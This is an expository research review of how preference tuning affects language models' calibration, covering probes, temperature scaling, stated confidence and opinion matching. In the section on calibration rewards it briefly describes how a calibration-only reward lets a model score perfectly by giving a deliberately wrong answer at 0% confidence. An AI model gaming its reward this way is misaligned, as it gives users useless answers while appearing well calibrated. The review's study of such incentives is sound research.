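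Measuring confidence only from the more reliable part of each solution helped somewhat. For the RLVR model, using the last 40% of each solution raised the accuracy of the vote among confident solutions from 62.8% to 63.3%. For the distilled model, using the first 60% raised it from 53.5% to 55.0%, still below the 58.5% from letting every solution vote. The researchers chose these ranges by looking at AIME 2024, which is also one of the four test sets and has only 30 problems, so the exact cut-offs may not carry over to other questions.

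## Does the uncertainty survive inside the tuned model?

If a tuned model answers "asthma" all ten times it is asked to diagnose the same patient, its uncertainty may be gone, or the network may still compute it without showing it in the output. Developers can recover the uncertainty by reading the model in a different way if the network still computes it, but they would have to retrain the model if it is gone.

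Suppose the base model gives asthma a probability of 70% for one patient and 40% for another, and is calibrated in both cases. If the tuned model gives 95% and 49%, its numbers are too high, but a fixed correction can map them back. If it gives 99% for both patients, no correction can recover the difference, although the network's activations may still show which diagnosis is more likely to be correct. If the activations don't differ in this way either, training has erased the information.

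A correction that works across many questions shows that the tuned model's output contains information about uncertainty, and a probe can show that its activations do. Tuning could have added that information, so showing that it was there before requires running the same test on the base model.

### Undoing the change with one temperature

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported an encouraging early result for an RLHF model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful and harmless. The model looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing its scores by the same temperature, 2.5, largely fixed the problem on three different evaluations.

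Dividing every score by T has the same effect as raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. If tuning had raised all the base model's probabilities to the power 2.5, a temperature of 2.5 would undo the change exactly. The table shows this for the cough example, along with two kinds of change that the same temperature can't undo. Each cell gives the probabilities of asthma, reflux and whooping cough, which start at 70%, 20% and 10%.

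| What tuning does | Tuned model | After a temperature of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Raises every probability to the power 2.5 | 95.1 / 4.2 / 0.7 | 70 / 20 / 10 |
| Raises every probability to the power 5 | 99.8 / 0.2 / under 0.1 | 90.7 / 7.4 / 1.9 |
| Uses the power 2.5 but swaps asthma and reflux | 4.2 / 95.1 / 0.7 | 20 / 70 / 10 |

In the first row, the repair works for other patients too. Tuning changes base probabilities of 40/35/25 to 49/35/15, and a temperature of 2.5 restores the base values.

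If tuning used the power 2.5 on some questions and 5 on others, no single temperature would correct both. A temperature of 2.5 would leave asthma at 91% in the second row, and a temperature of 5 would cut it to 52% in the first row. If tuning made reflux more likely than asthma, no temperature could reverse that, because dividing the scores by a positive number keeps their order. A very high temperature would only bring all three diagnoses closer to a third each.

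The KL-regularized optimum raises the starting probabilities to a common power only if rewards rise linearly with the logarithms of those probabilities, which preference data doesn't guarantee. So the result from Kadavath and colleagues is specific to their model, whose probabilities tuning had sharpened by a similar amount on all three evaluations. A single temperature can't store information about individual questions, so the information that separated the safe answers from the doubtful ones must already have been in the model's output.

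Kadavath and colleagues call this a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't repair. Using a single temperature does work on at least one later model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat.

A more flexible correction can also change the ranking of answers. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) describes vector scaling, which gives each token in the vocabulary its own multiplier and offset. This could remove a constant bias towards the letter A, for example. But vector scaling must learn many more parameters from labelled examples, so its success would be weaker evidence that the model's output already contained the information.

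### Reading confidence from the activations

A probe uses a model's internal activations instead of its output. To build one, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, record its activations at a chosen layer and position, and label each response right or wrong. They then fit a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. The simplest kind computes σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is an offset and σ converts the result to a probability. The language model stays frozen, so training the probe can't change what the model computes.

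Sarfati and colleagues probed Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a forecasting model trained from Qwen3-8B. On 3,020 forecasts, the model's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for the probe. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 93% came true 70% of the time, and those at 75% came true 44% of the time. The difference between stated confidence and the probe was larger in two general-purpose models. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.287 in GLM-4.7-Flash and 0.255 in GLM-4.5-Air, compared with 0.054 and 0.102 for the probes.

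Much of this signal was present before the forecaster had written any reasoning. A probe that used only the activations at the end of the prompt had an AUROC of about 0.76. Sarfati and colleagues also had a larger, 32-billion-parameter version of the model answer without reasoning. Its immediate answer matched its most common reasoned answer on 67% of the test questions, and its stated confidence barely changed (rank correlation 0.90).

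A probe that works on questions unlike its training data is more useful and is better evidence of a general signal. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a linear probe on 10,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to three other sets of factual questions. The probe used the model's activations from just after it finished reasoning, before it answered. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, a tuned model.

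| Questions | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The EntityQuestions result is the most impressive, because answers there were correct far less often than in the probe's training data, yet the probe stayed calibrated and separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.913. The SimpleQA result is easier to achieve, because a probe that gave every answer a confidence of 7% would have an ECE of zero. On a set of maths problems, the trained probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated.

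### How much of the calibration comes from the labels?

A probe learns from labelled answers how often the model is right, so it can be calibrated even if the activations contain nothing useful, simply by reporting the model's average accuracy for every answer. A probe that usually ranks correct answers above incorrect ones is better evidence of uncertainty inside the model, especially if it ranks them better than the model's output does.

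By this standard, the main result for Eternis-Forecaster is weak. The probe's AUROC was 0.756, against 0.758 for stated confidence, so the probe was no better at picking out the right forecasts. Its advantage was better calibration, which could have come from the labels. Calibration also depended on the probe's design. Two designs using the same model's activations both ranked forecasts well, and equally so, but one was persistently overconfident and the other was far better calibrated. The GLM-4.5-Air result is stronger because the probe's AUROC was 0.783, against 0.691 for stated confidence.

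A fairer comparison also uses labels to correct the confidence measures based on the model's output. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) does this with Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter curve from raw confidence to the chance of being right. Before the correction, the probes matched or beat the output-based measures. Afterwards, the output-based measures generally had lower ECEs than the probes, and the best probe led only slightly on the Brier score, 0.184 against 0.187.

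Xi and colleagues ran a similar test and extended it to new data. They fitted a flexible curve to Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on TriviaQA, which reduced its ECE there to 0.013, slightly better than the probe's. On the other three datasets, the same curve left an average ECE of 0.274, compared with 0.056 for the probe. Both methods used labels from TriviaQA alone, so labels can't explain the difference. The activations must have contained information about correctness that stated confidence didn't. The test doesn't show that the model's token probabilities lacked this information, because the researchers didn't recalibrate them in the same way.

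The probe might be detecting the general difficulty of a question rather than the limits of a particular model's knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by training base models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. They trained the whole network, so this was not strictly a probe. They then compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so part of the signal was specific to the model.

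The same experiment shows that poor results on new tasks don't necessarily mean that tuning damaged the model. It used a 52-billion-parameter base model, so preference training can't have caused the poor results. After training on TriviaQA alone, the model's predictions were well calibrated on TriviaQA but often poorly calibrated on other tasks, mostly because they were underconfident. On a task that involved predicting the last word of a passage, their AUROC was only 0.606, compared with 0.853 when the training included that task.

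Researchers also argue that if a very simple probe works, the information must already be in a usable form. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes were better calibrated than small neural networks, which fits that view. But each probe had only 600 training examples per subject, and the larger probes overfitted. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity*, the small neural network had a lower ECE after correction than the linear probe, 0.039 against 0.072.

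### What a correctness score leaves out

A correctness probe gives one number for one answer. If it gives asthma 70%, that number doesn't show how the other 30% divides between reflux and whooping cough. The spread of a base model's answers contains that split, and a user who wants to know what else might be causing the cough needs it.

Xi and colleagues found that their probe mostly distinguishes questions the model can answer from those it can't. When the model gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe ranked a right one above a wrong one only 65% of the time. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as taking the most common answer. The probe also missed confident misconceptions. Its average confidence was still 0.67 on multiple-choice questions where the model gave the same wrong answer whatever the order of the options.

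A model can also contain signs that an answer is doubtful without favouring the right one. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined wrong answers that tuned models gave with at least 95% confidence, measured by the average probability of the answer's tokens. On trivia questions, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 5 or 6 among all possible tokens. On questions about obscure subjects, the median rank was 16 in a Qwen model and 42 in a Mistral model. Lowering confidence in these wrong answers would improve calibration, but it wouldn't produce the right answers.

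Information in the activations may also be a poor guide to whether the final answer is right. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave four tuned models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong number. A linear probe detected the altered problems almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98. But among those problems, the same probe was near chance at predicting which ones would end in a wrong answer. The models' stated confidence collapsed to two extreme values, and the error rates at the two were indistinguishable.

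This result is a reason not to assume that whatever a probe detects is the model's uncertainty. It doesn't rule out a prediction of failure in the activations, because Goel and colleagues trained the probe to detect the wrong number and then tested it on a different task. A probe trained on the final outcomes might do better.

Sarfati and colleagues come closer to measuring how a model spreads probability over alternative answers. They made the 32-billion-parameter forecaster answer without reasoning, recorded its probabilities for the eight most likely answers, and sorted the questions by the entropy of those probabilities. This entropy predicted how accurate the model was when it did reason. It was right on 56% of questions in the lowest-entropy third, 39% in the middle third and 13% in the highest-entropy third.

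Reasoning then hid some of that spread by concentrating probability on the leading answer for two-thirds of the questions. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and settled on the same wrong answer 72% of the time. In such cases the right answer was usually missing from the early candidates too, so the spread was useful mainly for identifying likely errors. The training used verifiable rewards and started from an already tuned model, so the result shows that a useful spread can exist in a tuned model, but not that it survived preference training.

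### The same test before and after tuning

The most direct way to test whether the uncertainty survives tuning is to train a probe on the base model and apply it unchanged to the tuned one. If the probe still works, the tuned model's activations encode the same information in much the same form.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, did this with simple true and false statements, such as "The city of New York is in the United States". They averaged a model's activations separately over the true and the false statements, and used the difference as the weights of a probe. The table shows the probe's accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B and on Meta's fully tuned assistant. The probe was always tested on statements about a subject that was not in its training data.

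| Statements about | Base probe on base model | Tuned model's own probe | Base probe on tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish translations | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Animal classes | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| General facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The base model's probe worked about as well on the tuned model as the tuned model's own probe did, and results were similar for a version that had been through SFT alone. When the researchers added the direction found by the base model's probe to a tuned model's activations, it flipped answers between true and false about as effectively as the tuned model's own direction.

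This kind of transfer doesn't always happen. Du and colleagues ran a similar test on the direction that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Removing the tuned model's refusal direction cut its refusals from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction only cut them to 95%. Tuning had changed how the model represents refusal much more than how it represents truth.

These statements are much simpler than a diagnosis, though, and the test measures only how accurately a probe sorts them into true and false. A probe could sort them just as well after tuning even if its probabilities had become far too high. Neither this test nor the other comparisons of base and tuned models below check whether a probe trained on a base model stays calibrated on a tuned model's own answers.

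How well probes transfer between base and tuned models also depends on the position of the activations they use. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for an authorship task transferred with little loss when they used activations over the text itself, but only partially at the position where the model forms its answer. This fits the idea that tuning mostly changes how a model uses information it still has, although the study tested authorship rather than confidence.

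Other studies fit a new probe to each version of the model. This is weaker evidence of survival, because a new probe can succeed by finding information that tuning has moved or added. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), probes that judge whether statements are true made fewer errors on Olmo 3 after SFT, after DPO and at the end of tuning than on the base model, however many labels they had. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), which tests how well OLMo 2 7B keeps track of information in its prompt, probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at SFT and then levelled off through DPO and RLVR. Neither study found that DPO made the information harder to read, but according to the second, steady results from refitted probes don't prove that the encoded information stayed the same.

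Huang and colleagues ran a test closer to calibration, using 4,000 answers given with at least 95% confidence, half of them wrong. Probes near the end of the network separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.809 in what the paper calls the base version of Mistral 7B, and 0.804 after ten passes of DPO. Agreement between sampled answers predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in tuned ones.

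Taken at face value, this means DPO left the internal signal almost untouched, while tuning as a whole removed it from the samples. But the paper's figures are sometimes inconsistent. Its main comparison counts 97 confident errors for Mistral's base model, while the count given for the base checkpoint in its DPO experiments is 1,615. The "base" model in the probe test may therefore have already been through some tuning. If so, the test still suggests that further DPO does little harm to the signal, but it doesn't show what the earlier tuning did.

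Huang and colleagues locate the overconfidence in roughly the last 15% of the network's layers, where the gap between the scores of the top two tokens grows from almost nothing to more than four points. That would explain how earlier layers could keep a signal of uncertainty that is missing from the output. However, the base model's confident answers show the same jump, because the researchers selected answers with final confidence above 95% from both models. They also report that the tuned model's uncertainty was already much lower halfway through the layers, which is hard to reconcile with a cause only in the last ones.

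Du and colleagues found that base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights. These neurons, in the last layer, act like a built-in temperature, raising or lowering a model's confidence without changing which token ranks first. A change in them might have explained both why tuned models are overconfident and why a single temperature can correct this. The researchers didn't compare how strongly the neurons respond to a given question, so the neurons could still contribute to the overconfidence if tuning changed the signals that reach them.

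## Do tuned models state their confidence accurately?

A tuned model can give the same answer every time and still state its uncertainty in words. Suppose a model replies "Asthma, 70% confident" all twenty times someone describes the two-month cough. Its answer spread is zero, but if asthma is right in 70 of every 100 cases where the model writes this, its stated confidence is calibrated. It could also list the other probabilities, 20% for reflux and 10% for whooping cough.

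A tuned model can state its confidence accurately only if the network still computes a usable estimate and the written number depends on it. Probes of the network's internal states can predict correctness better than stated confidence does, which suggests that the estimate often exists but doesn't reach the text. The model also generates the number in the same way as the rest of its text, so training that concentrates probability on one answer can also concentrate it on one number. If the model writes 95% after every answer, neither its stated confidence nor the spread of its answers still shows its uncertainty.

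### Asking early RLHF models for a number

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested whether RLHF models could state their confidence accurately without extra training. They asked five models 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science exam questions (SciQ) and the 817 TruthfulQA questions. Token probabilities weren't available for most of the models, so the researchers measured confidence by the agreement among ten sampled answers. They compared this with the probability the model wrote beside a single guess, and with the highest probability it wrote when asked for four guesses. The table gives the ECE on SciQ.

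| Model | Agreement among ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Asking for one guess and a numerical confidence improved calibration only modestly on SciQ, and worsened it for both Claude models. Asking for four guesses cut the calibration error by 30% to 75% compared with sampling. On the trivia questions, one guess was enough, and GPT-4's ECE fell from 0.078 to 0.024. On TruthfulQA, every model stayed badly overconfident, with an ECE of at least 0.198 even with four guesses. Words such as "likely" worked about as well as numbers when converted to probabilities using a survey of how people interpret them.

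The comparison is somewhat unfair to sampling, because the top answer's share of ten samples tends to overstate a model's confidence, and the Claude samples left out the less probable tokens, which makes answers agree more. Stated confidence was better calibrated but not clearly better at identifying which answers to trust. On SciQ, a measure of how accuracy rises as one keeps only the most confident answers barely changed for the GPT models and fell for the other three. The study didn't ask base models to state their confidence, so it doesn't show whether preference training improved or damaged that ability.

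### Reward models that prefer high numbers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether the reward model contributes to overconfidence. They used RewardBench, a test set that pairs a better response with a worse one. They added a random confidence score to each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), and compared the rewards for copies of the same response that differed only in this score.

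The reward models preferred high confidence scores on good responses, which is reasonable, but also on the worse response of a pair. When the researchers gave the better response a low score and the worse one a high score, the reward models picked the worse one much more often than before. A DPO model, which acts as a reward model because its probabilities imply a reward for each response, had the same bias. Reward models rarely see explicit confidence scores in training, so they had little opportunity to learn that a high score on a bad answer is a fault.

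The bias matters only if training passes it on to the model. Leng and colleagues compared published models from before and after preference training, and in both pairs they tested, stated confidence moved towards the top of the scale. They also ran their own training. The results below are for Llama 3 8B answering without reasoning. The ordinary PPO run used prompts that never asked for a confidence score. A second run used the same reward model but asked for a score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. PPO-M and PPO-C are the two corrections.

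| ECE on | SFT | Ordinary PPO | PPO with confidence prompts | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |

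In Leng and colleagues' tests of Llama 3, ordinary PPO gave lower calibration error (ECE) than SFT in nine of twelve comparisons, counting tests with and without reasoning, although they write that PPO makes calibration worse. The main reason is that accuracy rose while confidence was already near its ceiling. On GSM8K with reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. Accuracy and ECE add up to nearly 1 both times, so the model was stating close to 100% confidence on almost everything before preference training. For Mistral 7B answering without reasoning, PPO raised ECE on five of the six sets, but by less than two points each time.

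The run with confidence prompts is better evidence that the bias spreads, because the reward model scored the stated confidence numbers directly. That run's expected calibration error was higher than ordinary PPO's in nine of twelve comparisons for Llama 3. On TruthfulQA, the model was right 44% of the time and stated an average confidence of about 99%.

PPO-M corrects the reward model. It trains the reward model further on pairs with added scores, so that a high score raises the reward of a preferred response and lowers that of a rejected one. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and removes the confidence score before the response is graded. Write r for that grade, Δ for a running average of recent grades and s for the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward is then

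r + 2(r − Δ)(s − 0.5)

If the running average is 1.0, an answer graded 1.5 receives a reward of 1.9 with a stated confidence of 90% and 1.1 with 10%. An answer graded 0.5 receives 0.1 with 90% and 0.9 with 10%. High confidence now raises the reward only when the answer's grade is above the running average.

Both corrections lowered ECE on all six sets without much change in accuracy, and neither requires the right answers. But AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.61, so the models mostly learned to state lower confidence overall, not to give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. PPO-C's formula also doesn't reward accurate probabilities. Its reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so it is always highest at 0% or 100%, and at 100% if the answer's expected grade is even slightly above average.

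### A reward for honest confidence

A proper scoring rule removes this incentive to exaggerate. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, gives an answer and writes a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

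The first term is the usual reward for being right, and the second subtracts the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by writing the true probability. The reward is then p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. Here are some possible replies about the cough.

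| Answer | Chance of being right | Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Asthma | 70% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Asthma | 70% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Reflux | 20% | 20% | 0.04 |
| Broken leg | 0% | 0% | 0 |

If the reward counts only correctness, a diagnosis of asthma that has a 70% chance of being right earns 0.70 on average, whatever confidence the model states. If the reward is only the Brier term, the model does best by diagnosing a broken leg, which is clearly wrong, and stating 0% confidence. That reply scores a perfect 0, while asthma with an honest 70% averages −0.21. Damani and colleagues warn that methods which reward only calibration encourage models to give wrong answers in this way.

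Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it doesn't work here because its penalty has no limit. If the best answer has a 50% chance of being right, giving it with 50% confidence earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. That is less than the 0 earned by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong with 0% confidence.

The best policy under RLCR still answers "asthma" every time, with a stated confidence of 70%. So the method can make stated confidence accurate without restoring any spread in the answers. Restoring that spread requires training that changes the answer distribution itself.

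Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that come with several paragraphs of evidence. They made some questions uncertain by removing some of the paragraphs the model needed. The table compares RLCR with RLVR, and with RLVR plus a second full-sized model trained only to predict whether the answers are right.

| Version | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | ECE on six other sets | AUROC on six other sets |
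|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR and second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The RLVR model's ECE equaled its error rate and its AUROC was 0.50, the same results it would get by writing 100% after every answer. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. On other kinds of questions, it was the best calibrated of the four, but its average gap between confidence and accuracy was still large, at 21 points. On those questions, it also gave high confidence to several conflicting answers to the same question, so the percentages added up to more than 100%.

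The reward accounted for most of the improvement in calibration. Prompting the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip that analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09.

None of these models went through preference training, so the experiment doesn't measure any harm from it. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models' repeated answers were usually well calibrated, yet the base model in this experiment stated its confidence very inaccurately. A well-calibrated spread of answers doesn't give a model the ability to state its confidence accurately. Much of the inaccuracy may therefore arise because models never learn this skill from next-token training, rather than because they lose it in preference training.

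### What the trained number tracks

Trained confidence may carry over poorly to new subjects because it partly measures something other than accuracy. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict how likely they were to answer a multiple-choice question correctly before they answered it. They read the prediction from a probe trained together with added weights in the network. Before training, the models' written estimates had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on topics left out of the training data.

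The researchers then compared the predictions with how concentrated each model's answers were, measured as one minus the ratio of the entropy over the options to the largest possible entropy. For Qwen3.5-9B on new medical topics, confidence correlated more strongly with concentration (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The difference showed on questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option, since it gave many of them high confidence. On arithmetic, where the new topics were close to the training topics, confidence correlated almost perfectly with accuracy (0.99).

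This weakens the claim that stated confidence can survive the loss of answer spread. In the cough example, tuning that sharpens the split from 70/20/10 to 95/3/2 raises concentration from 0.27 to 0.79 without adding any medical knowledge. If the trained confidence number mostly follows concentration, it could rise too. Yax and colleagues didn't test the effect of preference training, so this remains a possibility. Even then, the number would stay useful if sharpening affected all questions similarly, because training could fit it to the new relation between concentration and accuracy. It would stop being useful if concentration ended up close to 1 on nearly every question.

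### Flagging doubt before the end

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward of 2q − q² for right answers and −q² for wrong ones, where q is the model's stated confidence. This is RLCR's formula multiplied out. On factual questions, the ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy hardly changed (34.5% to 35.8%). Giving every answer a confidence of 36%, about the model's accuracy, would produce a Brier score of about 0.23, so the trained model's confidence must have been higher, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones.

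In a second experiment, the model was trained to write a marker for uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning, so that another program could look up the missing fact before the model answered. A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and scored 0 with it. If the model has a probability p of being right, its average score is 7p − 2 without the marker and 3.5p with it, so using the marker gives a higher average score whenever p is below about 57%. The marker therefore indicates whether the model's confidence is below that threshold, but not its exact level.

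After training, 58.7% of wrong answers came with the marker, up from 38.0%. Accuracy also rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but part of that gain may come from formatting, because the untrained model ended its reply with the required answer line only 59% of the time, while the trained model almost always did.

An agent, a model that acts in a series of steps, needs to predict whether its whole attempt will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained a tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to state its probability of success at every step, and scored each estimate against the final outcome with the Brier rule. The tasks were text versions of household chores, adventure games and online shopping. In live training on the household tasks, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

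Training raised the AUROC of the agent's confidence on recorded attempts from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. This overstates the agent's foresight, because the length of an attempt is a clue to its outcome. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the reply did better than the trained confidence in two of the three environments. After Hathidara controlled for both, the trained confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, compared with about 0.5 before training. The agent mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and could tell from the first step. It was much less able to tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task.

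The recorded attempts also show that training can make a model's written confidence more informative while making its token probabilities less so, although this wasn't preference training. Before training, low token entropy predicted success better than the model's stated confidence did in all three environments. Training cut the entropy about sixfold. Afterward, in the games and the shopping tasks, low entropy slightly predicted failure, with AUROCs of 0.40 and 0.43, while stated confidence predicted success, with AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.85.

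### Good probabilities from frontier systems

Most of the trained models in these experiments are small. There are hardly any published figures on stated confidence for the strongest models of 2026, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the developers' reports they reviewed. They also point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing.

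Forecasting contests give indirect evidence. Contestants assign probabilities to future events, so they can't look up or memorise the answers, and scoring well requires probabilities that are informed and reasonably calibrated. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares bots built on language models with ten professional forecasters on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). They had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot.

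Other contests point the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced a similar result in July 2026, though the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, bots held five of the top ten places in late August, according to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. (De Neufville works with a company that enters such contests.)

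These results measure whole bots, which typically search for news, run a model several times and combine the forecasts. After the autumn 2025 contest, Metaculus surveyed 39 bot developers and concluded that the design of this added software matters much more once everyone is using frontier models. The search may matter less. In the spring contest, Metaculus ran eleven bots on DeepSeek-R1 with different search setups, and the differences in their scores could have been noise.

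Averaging helps because the Brier score penalises large errors heavily. If two forecasts for an event are 95% and 45% and the event doesn't happen, their Brier scores average 0.55, while the averaged forecast of 70% scores 0.49. An averaged forecast never scores worse than the average of its members' scores. But it can score worse than the best member, and a team of all 274 bots still trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. Software can also recalibrate the forecasts of a model that often gives 95% when 80% is right, and capping extreme probabilities reduces the penalty when a 99% forecast is wrong. So a bot can score well even if its underlying model is overconfident.

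But none of these steps can turn a constant number into a useful forecast, so a bot whose model gave 95% for every event would lose badly to professionals. The near-tie suggests that current tuned models, given good information, still assign higher probabilities to likely events than to unlikely ones. It doesn't show how well calibrated a single reply to an ordinary user is, or whether the same models would have forecast better without preference training.

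## Do tuned models still reflect how human opinion is divided?

On survey questions about values, the spread of a model's answers is meant to match the split in human opinion. If a population splits 60/40 in favour of lowering the voting age to 16, and preference training has amplified that majority into near-unanimity in the model's answers, the model almost never gives the minority's view.

*Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model could represent divided opinion. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population does, so if 60% of that population says "yes", the model says "yes" about 60% of the time. An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable views in a single reply. A steerably pluralistic model can take up whichever perspective the prompt specifies.

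Tuned models' token probabilities usually match the division of human opinion less closely than base models' do. But part of the base models' advantage comes from their flatter distributions, which score well even if the model knows little about public opinion.

### Measuring the distance from a population

Researchers usually compare the probability a model assigns to each answer letter in a multiple-choice survey question with the share of people who chose that option.

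One common measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance. Write P for the people's distribution, Q for the model's and M for the average of the two. The distance is

D(P, Q) = √[½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)]

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Natural logarithms make every distance 17% smaller, which doesn't affect comparisons between models. If people split 60/40 on a question and the model splits 95/5, the average of the two distributions is 77.5/22.5. The KL divergences of the human and model distributions from that average are 0.110 and 0.171 bits. Their mean is 0.141, and the distance is the square root of that mean, 0.37.

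| Model's yes/no split | Distance from a 60/40 public |
|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0 |
| 50/50 | 0.09 |
| 40/60 | 0.17 |
| 95/5 | 0.37 |

A model that gets the majority opinion wrong can therefore be closer to the public's spread of opinion than one that gets it right but assigns it too much probability. A model that has no information about public opinion and splits its probability evenly is closer than either.

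Jensen–Shannon distance ignores the order of the options, which matters on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all". The Wasserstein distance accounts for order by multiplying the probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other by the number of steps it moves. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) divides this distance by its largest possible value and subtracts the result from 1, so that 1 is a perfect match. An uninformative model can also score high on this measure. If people divide 10/40/40/10 over four options, a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.90.

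### The first comparisons of base and tuned models

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on 1,498 questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans, and scored how closely the models' answers matched those of different groups. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.792 for political moderates, while its text-davinci-003, which had gone through RLHF, scored 0.705. The drop was larger for very conservative respondents (0.772 to 0.661) than for liberals (0.774 to 0.721). Among these three groups, davinci matched moderates best, while text-davinci-003 matched liberals best.

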